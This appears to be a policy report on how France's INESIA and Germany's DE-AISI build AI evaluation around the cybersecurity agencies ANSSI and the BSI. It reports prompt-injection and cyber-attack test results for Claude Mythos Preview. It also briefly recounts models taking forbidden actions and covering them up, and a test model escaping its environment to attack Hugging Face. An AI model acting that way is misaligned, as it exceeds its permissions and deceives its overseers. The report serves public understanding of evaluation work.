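# Cybersecurity agencies as hosts of AI evaluation in France and Germany

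## What AI evaluation is, and why cybersecurity agencies came to do it

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, and of products that use them, to find out what they can do, how they fail and what harm could follow. Companies test their own models before release. Since late 2023 several governments have set up teams to test them too, so that the state does not have to rely on developers' claims. France and Germany have put much of this work in or around their national cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI. In January 2025 France announced INESIA, an evaluation institute that joins ANSSI with three other public bodies. On 8 June 2026 Germany decided to set up its AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), with the BSI and the Federal Network Agency as its core (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

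### Three questions under one word

People use "evaluation" for three quite different questions. The first is whether someone can attack an AI system, and the second is whether a model can help someone attack others. The third is whether the model poses dangers beyond computer networks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or behaviour that its operators cannot control.

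Claude Mythos Preview can serve as the example for all three. The American company Anthropic announced this large language model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a limited set of partner organisations got access, for defensive security work. Anthropic still published the model's test results in its *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long.

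An attacker can manipulate an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without breaking into any system. The agent reads web pages and emails on its user's behalf, and it may mistake an instruction hidden in a web page for a command from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's resistance to it with Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks over repeated attempts. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, in extended-thinking mode, a single attempt succeeded 0.43 percent of the time. With 200 attempts per goal, Shade succeeded at least once on 21.43 percent of the goals, and Anthropic's additional safeguards did not lower that figure. In coding environments with the safeguards on, all of Shade's attempts failed.

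So the answer depends on where the model works and how long the attacker can keep trying. A tester who reports only the single-attempt rate makes the product look safer than it is. The result also depends on which model the attacks were written for. Professional testers wrote browser attacks that worked at least once in 80 percent of 148 test environments against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Against Mythos Preview, the same attacks worked in one environment. Anthropic cautions that attacks written for the older model may miss weaknesses specific to the new one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, later achieved the best result yet on a separate Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But old attacks are a weak test of any new model, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

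A model's resistance to hijacking has no bearing on its ability to attack other systems. Mythos Preview resisted hijacking well, which is reassuring, but it also did well at attacking, which is worrying. The best public evidence on its attacking ability comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

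Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps. The institute therefore built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, built around the technology that runs industrial plants. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model had finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

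These networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, and that nobody can yet say how it would fare against well-defended ones. How quickly capabilities change matters as much as their current level, since a government that tests a model once, or waits for another government's findings, may be relying on figures that are a month out of date.

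Evaluating the wider dangers requires different methods and different people. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons, and the higher one if it can help expert-backed teams to produce new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The company had specialists question a version of Mythos Preview that lacked safeguards. It also ran "uplift" trials, which measure how much further people get with the model than they would with the tools of 2023. In one trial, people with doctorates in biology tried to work out a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the higher threshold. It found it hard to be confident about the lower one, and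 it applied its filters and access controls.

On loss of control, Anthropic rated the risk from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its staff had, in rare cases, seen models take clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seem to cover them up. Before letting employees use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure.

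These are all a company's judgements of its own product, although outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model too. Anthropic concedes that Mythos Preview now scores at or near the maximum on many of its objectively marked tests, so its conclusions rely more on trends and staff impressions. To check these conclusions, an outside evaluator would need biologists, chemists and machine-learning researchers, few of whom work in network defence.

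### What a cybersecurity agency does

A national cybersecurity agency protects the state's own networks, deals with serious incidents, certifies security products and issues guidance. According to ANSSI's *What we do*, the French agency also helps to design cybersecurity regulation and monitors whether organisations follow it. The German agency can also warn the public about a specific product, but says it uses this power carefully because a warning may seriously harm the manufacturer.

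ANSSI (*Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information*) was created by a decree of 7 July 2009 and reports to the Prime Minister through the SGDSN, the secretariat for defence and national security. It handled 4,386 security events in 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 56* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing. At that hearing, ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, described the agency as neither an intelligence service nor an investigative one.

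The BSI (*Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*) began work on 1 January 1991, and the Federal Ministry of the Interior oversees it. It is based in Bonn and, according to its *organisational overview*, employs around 1,650 computer scientists, physicists, mathematicians and other specialists.

Of these tasks, certification is the closest to AI evaluation. As the BSI describes the procedure, a manufacturer applies for a certificate and chooses a laboratory that the BSI has licensed. The laboratory tests the product against uniform criteria, and the BSI guarantees that the tests are consistent and impartial. A buyer can then see what level of security the product offers without relying on the manufacturer's claims. Governments now want much the same thing for AI models, which helps explain why they looked to the agencies that already provide it for firewalls and smart cards.

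The procedure does not carry over easily to AI, however. The BSI acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence* that the standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI systems, because these are built differently. One of its examples is traffic sign recognition software, which has to work in bad weather, with a damaged camera or with dirt on the sign, so a tester must measure how it copes with random changes in its input. The BSI came to AI as one more technology it had to secure. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, it set up a centre of excellence for AI to coordinate the new criteria, methods and tools that auditors would need. The systems in question were mostly classifiers in cars and biometric scanners.

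Both agencies still sort the subject in that spirit. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* has three headings: the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI, and cybersecurity in the face of AI. The BSI's three are almost the same: IT security for AI, IT security with AI, and AI-driven attacks. In both schemes, the first heading concerns whether someone can attack AI systems, the second concerns AI as a tool for defenders, and the third concerns whether models help attackers. Neither scheme covers biological weapons or loss of control, because both agencies were mapping where AI meets IT security. Their experience does not extend to those two risks.

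In its description of itself for the leHACK security conference, ANSSI stresses that France strictly separates defensive from offensive cyber missions and that its own role is defence. Defenders need to study attacks, so this separation need not stop ANSSI from measuring how well a model attacks, but it does mean that the people who carry out offensive operations for the French state work elsewhere.

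Cybersecurity agencies have meanwhile had to deal with one of the wider dangers, AI agents escaping their developers' control. When such an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim has a cybersecurity incident, even if a safety researcher would call it something else. In July 2026 an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The BSI looked into the case, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, an October 2026 news report on the German government's answers to parliamentary questions. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has since accused all the large AI developers, American and Chinese, of paying far too little attention to security. Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she wants binding rules for autonomous agents and a body that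 checks whether companies comply.

### AI safety institutes and the Seoul statement

By then, governments had settled on a new kind of organisation for testing advanced models, the AI safety institute or AI security institute. This is a public or state-backed body that researches AI risks, tests models and writes guidance. It usually cannot fine companies or ban products, but it gives evidence to regulators and ministers, who decide what to do with it. The UK government claims to have launched the world's first at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted in 2024 that the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed within months.

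At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries, including France and Germany, and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which the UK government published. The signatories praised the existing institutes and said they aimed to link such bodies in an international network. They said they might work together to share information about what models can do, monitor incidents, build evaluations, and make their technical methods compatible. The wording is noncommittal throughout ("may include", "as appropriate", "we intend"), and the text sets no deadline or budget.

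The statement is an annex to the leaders' declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the declaration, the participants backed efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A government could therefore found a new body or enlarge an existing one. Britain runs its institute alongside its National Cyber Security Centre, and the two publish advice together. France and Germany built around their existing agencies. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany's decision came more than two years after Seoul.

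### The EU AI Office and the question of capacity

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different purposes, under the Union's AI Act. The provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area is an Irish subsidiary. The Office is most concerned with models that carry "systemic risk", which under the Act means a significant impact on the Union market and harms that can spread at scale along the chain of companies using a model. As Pralle and colleagues emphasise, however, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and a model might endanger one country's power grid or ministries in ways that a test of its effects on the Union market would not reveal. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the AI Office.

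Europe has thus given the AI Office the legal duty to oversee the most capable models, while much of the state's technical skill in security is in national agencies in Paris and Bonn. The question here is whether those agencies can supply continental Europe with evaluation capacity that the AI Office lacks. The division of formal responsibilities does not answer it. The British institute published its first results on Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced the model. mobiFlip reports that by late October 2026 the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run any tests of its own.

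## How France combines ANSSI, research institutes and the defence AI agency

France announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. According to *INESIA* (2025), an article in the French IT publication LeMagIT, six of the ten countries that signed the Seoul declaration had already named a safety institute by July 2024, while France, Germany, Italy and Australia had not. France still had no institute when the institutes' network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, attended the welcome evening and then met American technology companies.

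The think tank Institut Montaigne had earlier called for a French AI authority with its own evaluation centre. The government chose something much lighter.

### An institute that does not exist in law

INESIA's task is to bring together France's existing evaluation and security bodies without creating a new legal structure, according to the launch communiqué in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l'Institut national pour l'évaluation*. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, makes the same point. INESIA has no legal personality, but it gives its members a common strategy.

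A body without legal personality cannot employ anyone, sign a contract or own a computer. If a developer lends France a model to test, the agreement has to be with ANSSI, Inria or another legal entity. If the work requires a biologist, one of the members has to hire her. The communiqué names two steering bodies and four members but no director, and it gives no staff numbers or budget. LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and one of the four members, mentions support from the state investment plan France 2030 but gives no amount.

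INESIA has no power over companies either. LeMagIT expected it to issue mainly advisory opinions and thought it less important than the government's publicity suggested. Other governments gave the job to a single organisation, such as the standards agency NIST in the United States and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the United Kingdom.

A federation has a clear advantage in being able to start at once with people who already know the work. However, nobody in it works only for the institute unless a member organisation assigns them to it.

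### Two supervisors and four members

The SGDSN steers INESIA on the Prime Minister's behalf, together with the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Each has close ties to one of INESIA's members. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and the DGE handles the administration and finances of PEReN, the state's pool of experts on digital regulation. LeMagIT wrote that the design reflected the layers of the French administration but was logical on the whole.

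INESIA's two supervisors want different things from evaluation, because the SGDSN deals with threats to the state and the DGE helps French businesses grow. The government asked for both in its communiqué, which gives INESIA the job of analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the enforcement of AI regulation, and measuring how well and how reliably models perform. The government also presented safety as a condition for the spread of AI in medicine, education and industry. A test that finds a product unreliable serves that aim in the long run, but the DGE may not welcome the result if it supports the company selling the product.

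ANSSI contributes its experience of security testing and certification, and Inria, the national research institute for digital science, contributes researchers. Inria had separate agreements with ANSSI, LNE and PEReN for several years before INESIA's launch, and the speakers in the Inria interview recall more than a year of joint work on evaluation. For example, Inria runs the RegalIA project with PEReN, under Benoît Rottembourg. INESIA therefore gave existing relationships a common name and leadership.

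LNE claims more than 15 years of work on AI and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics. This record is evidence that it can design repeatable tests and compare products fairly. But much of the work must predate today's large language models, so it provides little evidence that LNE can evaluate frontier models. A laboratory can be very good at measuring a speech recogniser's error rate without knowing how to test whether a model can break into a company network.

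PEReN analyses online platforms for the authorities that regulate them. It answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, and according to LeMagIT it has recently worked on AI risks. No member of INESIA specialises in biological or chemical weapons, so the institute would have to bring in that expertise.

### The work programme for 2026 and 2027

The four members worked without an agreed programme until they published one about a year after the launch. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, in three groups (regulation, systemic risks, and performance and reliability), plus shared work that supports all three.

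The most developed project is SEPIA, short for the security of AI products, which ANSSI has led since 2025. ANSSI, Inria and LNE draw on the CESTI, licensed laboratories that test IT products for security certificates, and on AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's agency for defence AI. They want a method for judging the security of AI systems and of security products that use AI. They have begun by listing known attacks and ways to prevent them or limit the damage. They will then develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester attacks the system as an intruder would. Outside auditors will carry out these tests, and LeMagIT expects ANSSI to certify the auditors.

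This applies the certification procedure for firewalls and smart cards to AI. It suits a market with many products, because ANSSI does not have to examine each one itself. It is much less useful for frontier models, because there are few of them, they change within weeks, and even with a good method an auditor can do little if the developer refuses access. SEPIA also covers only whether someone can attack an AI system, not how well a model can attack other systems.

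Another project would also test products, in this case detectors of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. ANSSI and PEReN are to build an open-source reference library for testing these detectors on public content, with help from Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign interference online.

The rest of the regulatory work is support. France has chosen at least 16 national authorities to enforce the AI Act, and INESIA is to supply them with evaluation tools. The DGE will hold a meeting every three months to keep the members informed about how the Act is being applied.

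The projects on systemic risks come closer to what the British institute does. INESIA wants an independent view of the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now assess with their own methods. LeMagIT noted that outsiders generally had to take the developers' word on the most serious ones, which are offensive cyber capabilities and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. This is no longer quite true for cyber attacks, since the British institute published its own measurements of Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it still helps explain why a French evaluator would be useful.

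However, the members have mostly planned preparatory work here, which has to be done before a serious test of a model. They are to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and assemble test data. They will take the same approach to AI agents, and may share the results with the other institutes in the network.

The performance group will organise open challenges on specific evaluation tasks for French and foreign participants, but the details are still vague. The shared work includes an annual scientific meeting and, more importantly, software and hardware for running evaluations, with data sets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents. INESIA intends to list these components as open source. Other laboratories could then check and reuse them, but developers can also train their models on published test questions, which inflates the scores. Tests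 for dangerous abilities may have to stay partly secret for that reason, and because the questions could help an attacker.

Anne Le Hénanff, by then minister for AI, said that the programme gave INESIA a clear and ambitious course. LeMagIT pointed out that the most important results had no public delivery dates, and described only SEPIA's list of attacks as already in progress. In July 2026, when France and Germany agreed to cooperate more closely on evaluation, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) still called INESIA a "future" institute, a year and a half after its launch.

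The slip is unfair to the members, who had been working all along, but it is understandable. INESIA's plans are most concrete where ANSSI already had a procedure to adapt, and vaguest on frontier models, where France would have to build something new.

### Inria's evaluation programme

Some of that new work may come from Inria. A few days after the Seoul summit in May 2024, months before INESIA existed, Inria and LNE signed a framework agreement for a programme called "Évaluation de l'IA" (AI evaluation). LeMagIT reported at INESIA's launch that the two wanted to steer research on assessing AI risks, create tests and set up the infrastructure to run them.

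On 22 September 2026, Inria announced the launch of a programme called Évaluation de l'IA (AI evaluation), which it runs under France 2030 as the state's programme agency for digital research. The programme has 13.5 million euros to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service. The notice does not give the number of years the money covers, so the figure cannot be compared with another institute's annual budget.

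The notice does not mention INESIA, but the two are connected because Inria and LNE are both INESIA members and France 2030 supports both. The 13.5 million euros belong to a programme that Inria runs and are not INESIA's budget. INESIA is a federation with no legal personality, so it is natural for the state to give the money to a member that can hire people and sign contracts. Whether the other members benefit depends on how well they cooperate.

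A research programme does not automatically produce a team that can test a new model within weeks of its announcement. Researchers usually choose their own questions and take the time they need. Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, said at a press conference that researchers would have to change their ways drastically because they now had to do very high-level research in a hurry, according to Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*. He added that few experts had expected the systemic risks of AI to grow so fast.

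When a journalist asked him which criteria a good evaluation should use, he referred to the AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rather than naming any. He cared more that Inria should have its own criteria and test benches, which would give developers a reason to talk to it. He thought evaluation would remain a utopia if developers refused to share certain information, such as a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and on which its behaviour depends.

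Inria needs credibility to get access to models, but it can hardly become credible at testing frontier models without having tested some. A laboratory can try to get around this by developing its methods on models whose weights are public, showing that these methods find faults the developers missed, and then approaching the companies that keep their models closed. That takes time, though, and success would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

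Sportisse spoke of a real repositioning of public research and cited Inria's part in INESIA as an example of a lasting priority. He described what Inria needs to evaluate the most advanced models but did not yet present results.

### The defence council of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, three weeks after Inria's announcement, President Emmanuel Macron devoted a meeting of the Defence and National Security Council to AI. In this council, the president and senior ministers set policy on nuclear deterrence, intelligence, economic security and major crises. According to Report's *Macron to convene Defense and National Security Council meeting on AI* (2026), the presidency compared AI to space and nuclear energy as a strategic field and wanted the meeting to establish security frameworks and anticipate future problems.

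The French technology site Clubic listed the Prime Minister, Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, and the chief of the defence staff, General Fabien Mandon, among those expected at the meeting. They were to examine the risks that AI poses to public bodies and companies, and settle France's priorities at home and in Europe. Clubic's report, published the next day, gives this agenda but no decisions. The meeting is good evidence that the presidency takes the subject seriously, but it does not indicate any new money or powers for INESIA.

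One strength of the French arrangement is that evaluators have a short route to the president, because the SGDSN prepares these councils, steers INESIA and houses ANSSI. If they found that a new model could cripple a hospital network, they could probably warn him sooner than an independent research institute could. This helps only if the evaluators have findings to pass on, and Clubic mentions none from INESIA.

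ANSSI also has other work to do. According to Clubic, a cybersecurity bill would put some 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors under security obligations, up from six sectors now, and ANSSI would check that they comply. When the article appeared, the National Assembly had just postponed its debate on the bill again, almost two years after the EU's deadline. In his preface to ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), Vincent Strubel called even a crisis exercise with 1,263 organisations modest for a country the size of France, which has to prepare for attacks on a far larger scale. If the bill passes, ANSSI will have to divide its specialists between frontier models and thousands of hospitals, companies and local authorities.

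On 9 November, less than four weeks after the council, Macron held a remote meeting with governments and seven technology companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The presidency published a joint text, Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026), in which the signatories stressed that frontier models cross national borders. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers committed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Independent evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

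The presidency's statement supports independent evaluation in general, which on paper is what a French evaluator needs, but it does not oblige any company to open its next model to INESIA. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the statement. At the meeting, which France itself had convened, the British Prime Minister offered the expertise of his country's institute and his Japanese counterpart referred to hers, but INESIA does not appear in Libnanews's account.

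### AMIAD and the military side

Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense*, an article on the security of military AI, gives two examples of AMIAD's work for the armed forces. In June 2025 AMIAD signed a research agreement with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation on AI in air combat. A few months earlier it had launched Pendragon, a project to give the French army, by 2027, a force of robots coordinated by a collective AI.

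AMIAD is not one of INESIA's four members, but it co-signed ANSSI's 2025 risk analysis of AI and takes part in SEPIA, an ANSSI-led project that gives it a working link to INESIA. The link makes sense because military and civilian systems share some weaknesses. The armed forces have had rules for protecting their computer networks for years, but, as Theatrum Belli argues, they must also consider attacks on the AI system itself, including its model or training data. An attacker who tampers with training data can mislead a battlefield robot or a bank's fraud detector, and a list of known attacks helps defenders of both.

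The overlap is much smaller on what frontier models can do. An army deploying robots has to know whether they recognise their targets, keep working when the enemy jams their signals and stay under command. Knowing this does not help establish whether a commercial language model can plan an intrusion or help someone make a pathogen. AMIAD may well have staff who could study such questions, but its part in SEPIA does not show that they do so for INESIA.

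Likewise, AMIAD's computing power should not be assumed to add to France's civilian evaluation capacity, even though both belong to the state. LeMagIT reports that AMIAD contributes to SEPIA's methods, but does not mention shared machines. A computer that handles classified military data is also an awkward place to test a foreign company's model, because the ministry would have to protect its secrets from the model, and the developer would want to protect the model's weights from the ministry.

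In the Ministère des Armées communiqué *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (19 June 2026), Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest because France has to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The wording is close to that of Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member states withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm the essential interests of their security. Even if AMIAD learned something important about a frontier model through its military work, France could have legal grounds for keeping it from the AI Office.

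## How Germany built its institute around the BSI

Germany started later than France and built on a single agency, the BSI. Until June 2026 Germany had no state institute for testing advanced AI models, and the BSI led the government's work on AI security, according to DPA International's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), a news agency report. The BSI also represented Germany at an international meeting on common AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, a report from the same agency.

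### The proposals

Others had wanted a separate institute for more than a year. Kira, the German centre for AI risks, called for one in an entry in parliament's lobby register, *AI Security Institute* (2025). It asked the government to found an independent scientific body, modelled on those abroad, to work on AI-assisted threats to national security, and said the institute should not be a regulator.

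In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a broader design called DAISI. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* lists seven of them, three from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), two from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and one each from Oxford and Freiburg. One of the seven, Kevin Baum, warned against building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wanted a "roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, industry, science and politics, and to authorities such as the BSI and the Federal Network Agency.

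The Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*, or BNetzA) regulates Germany's energy, telecommunications, postal and railway networks. The researchers had proposed an institute that would connect to several organisations, including BNetzA and the BSI. The government instead built the first version of its institute from these two agencies and left out the research centres. France, by contrast, had made Inria and LNE full members of INESIA alongside ANSSI.

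The government acted after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate about whether attackers could use the model against the German financial system. According to CERTAIN, the BSI and the digital and interior ministries were already discussing an institute by then.

### The council's decision and the launch

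The National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, made the decision on 8 June 2026. The government had created the council the year before to react faster to crises and threats. At the same meeting, the council discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in a crisis. The ministers thus treated AI evaluation as a matter of national security from the start, as France had done by putting INESIA partly under the SGDSN.

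The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports a fairly narrow goal for the institute, which was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. The institute was to analyse what such models can do, work more closely with its foreign counterparts and agree common standards with them.

The next day, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further and told reporters at an EU meeting in Luxembourg that world-class experts would quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. He cited the British institute as an example to follow. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also welcomed the German plan. In a statement of 9 June, when the German institute still had no name or site, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was catching up with countries such as Britain, the United States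 and France, which already had institutes.

In July, members of parliament asked about the institute's long-term legal structure, and the government replied that it could not yet give details. In early August, a spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly said the institute's core was already operational. According to Pralle and colleagues, the spokesperson described a modular, step-by-step build-up and said exchanges with France, the United Kingdom and the AI Office had begun.

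The official launch followed in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The interior and digital ministries issued a joint statement and gave DE-AISI its German name, AISI Deutschland. Its first task is to judge the opportunities and risks AI models create for Germany. It is also meant to make the country more resilient, advise the government and work with "European and transatlantic partners". The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the institute gave Germany a basis for catching up internationally in AI. His remark suggests that the interior ministry, too, expects the institute to give German industry some help as well as look for dangers.

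On 5 August, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary declared in the lobby register that it supported a German AI safety institute and was contributing its experience from abroad (OpenAI, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). The government had decided in principle to create one two months earlier, so the company could mainly hope to influence its design. A developer that wants the institute to exist may be more willing to let it test models, but it also has an interest in what the institute may do with the results.

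### Two phases and two kinds of safety

DE-AISI is to grow in two phases. In the first it is "virtual", meaning it relies on the structures and skills of the BSI and BNetzA. The BSI handles security and BNetzA handles safety, while the interior and digital ministries share political responsibility. In the second phase the government wants to add subjects and capacity, and to decide where the institute will finally be based. It has set no date for this.

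German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both security and safety, so officials use the English terms to divide the work. dpa-AFX defines security as protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse, which is close to what the BSI has worked on since 2019.

Safety has had several meanings within three months. In June dpa-AFX described it as making sure AI products do nothing dangerous, or do not suggest a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. The agency's English service said the same day that it meant keeping models from becoming dangerous for humanity. By the end of August the examples were a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray. When the digital ministry announced the launch, it pointed to increasingly concrete risks from loss of control, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI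 to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

These are very different jobs. Measuring how often a medical system misses tumours requires X-rays with known diagnoses and a way of counting errors. Testing whether a frontier model would evade its operators' control requires access to the model, people who know how such models are trained, and experiments that nobody has fully standardised yet. A product regulator could learn the first job fairly quickly, but it has no particular advantage in the second.

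The division is also hard to apply to the incidents that worried ministers most. Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their models broke into the systems of real companies during tests, and dpa-AFX cites these cases to show that security and safety are not always separable. Nobody had attacked the models or deliberately directed them at those companies, so under the agency's definitions this was unintended behaviour and a matter for BNetzA. But the companies' networks had been breached, and the experts in investigating breaches work at the BSI, which did look into the attack on Hugging Face.

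The two agencies may examine such cases together. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice on the city's business portal, invest-in.berlin, describes them as jointly studying leading models, mainly their cyber capabilities and increasingly the risk of losing control over them. That would be sensible, but the BSI would probably have to do most of the technical work at first because BNetzA received its main powers over AI only a month before the launch.

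### BNetzA's other job

Those powers come from the KI-MIG, the German law that implements the EU's AI Act. Parliament adopted it on 11 June 2026 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), three days after the National Security Council decided on the institute. It took effect on 29 July. By then Germany was almost a year behind the EU's deadline for naming its authorities, which was 2 August 2025 according to the government's bill, published by the Bundestag.

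The law makes BNetzA the market surveillance authority for the AI Act. It will check AI systems in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also enforces the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules within its remit. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to BNetzA, which forwards the complaint if another authority is responsible.

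There are many such authorities, because Germany wanted companies to keep the supervisors they knew. For example, the financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for banks and insurers, and the federal states' media authorities remain responsible for the media. A coordination centre at BNetzA helps the authorities with difficult cases and tries to keep their interpretations of the Act consistent. BNetzA also advises small companies through a service desk and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which they can develop and test AI systems with the regulator's help.

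DE-AISI does none of this work. Suppose an employer in Hamburg buys software that assigns staff shifts and runs on an American company's frontier model. BNetzA can check whether the software complies with the AI Act, and the AI Office supervises the American company as the model's provider. DE-AISI would try to find out what the model can do when misused or when acting without instructions, and would report this to the German government. It could not order the employer, the software maker or the American company to change anything.

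The ministries describe DE-AISI as a centre of expertise for analysis, operations and strategic advice, and explicitly say it is not a regulator. The BSI has also said that the institute will not carry out market surveillance. The institute's non-regulatory role and the choice of Berlin as its first site are the only important features of the design that look settled.

BSI president Claudia Plattner has called for binding rules for AI agents. Presse Augsburg reports that these rules would establish who owns an agent, who gave it its task and what it may do. DE-AISI can help work out how to test for compliance, but its present mandate does not allow it to check compliance itself.

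The separation between the institute and enforcement is also mostly formal for now. One part of BNetzA enforces the AI Act while another helps to run DE-AISI, which has promised not to enforce it. Pralle and colleagues note that the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. They suggest that the institute could limit its cooperation with both agencies to general findings and withhold confidential information about individual developers. This could work once DE-AISI has its own staff, but in the first phase the people who would have to withhold that information work for those agencies.

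### What the mandate leaves open

The most important open question is which dangers DE-AISI will examine. The council spoke mainly of cybersecurity. The two-agency core added safety, whichever sense was meant, and Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister, has since indicated that the institute will cover more subjects as it grows. The August announcement also widened the institute's audience to businesses and civil society, which are to receive its security-relevant findings, but did not clearly define which subjects it will cover.

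Bitkom and the DFKI researchers disagree about how broad DE-AISI's remit should be. According to Wählisch, Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. The DFKI researchers would add privacy, ethics and human oversight, and the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Wählisch sees the first plan as a specialist laboratory and the second as a public institution that studies how AI affects people.

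Industry associations object to the wider plan because other authorities already deal competently with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. The associations have an interest in keeping the institute away from these subjects, but their argument is good. BNetzA now has to check AI in workplaces and schools, while few if any German authorities can assess whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. A small institute that took on the whole DFKI list would have little time left for such assessments.

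A narrow institute would still need to cover more than computer networks. According to Pralle and colleagues, the current proposals for its long-term form include CBRN risks and loss of control, much like the British institute's programme. The second phase would have to bring in specialists the first phase lacks.

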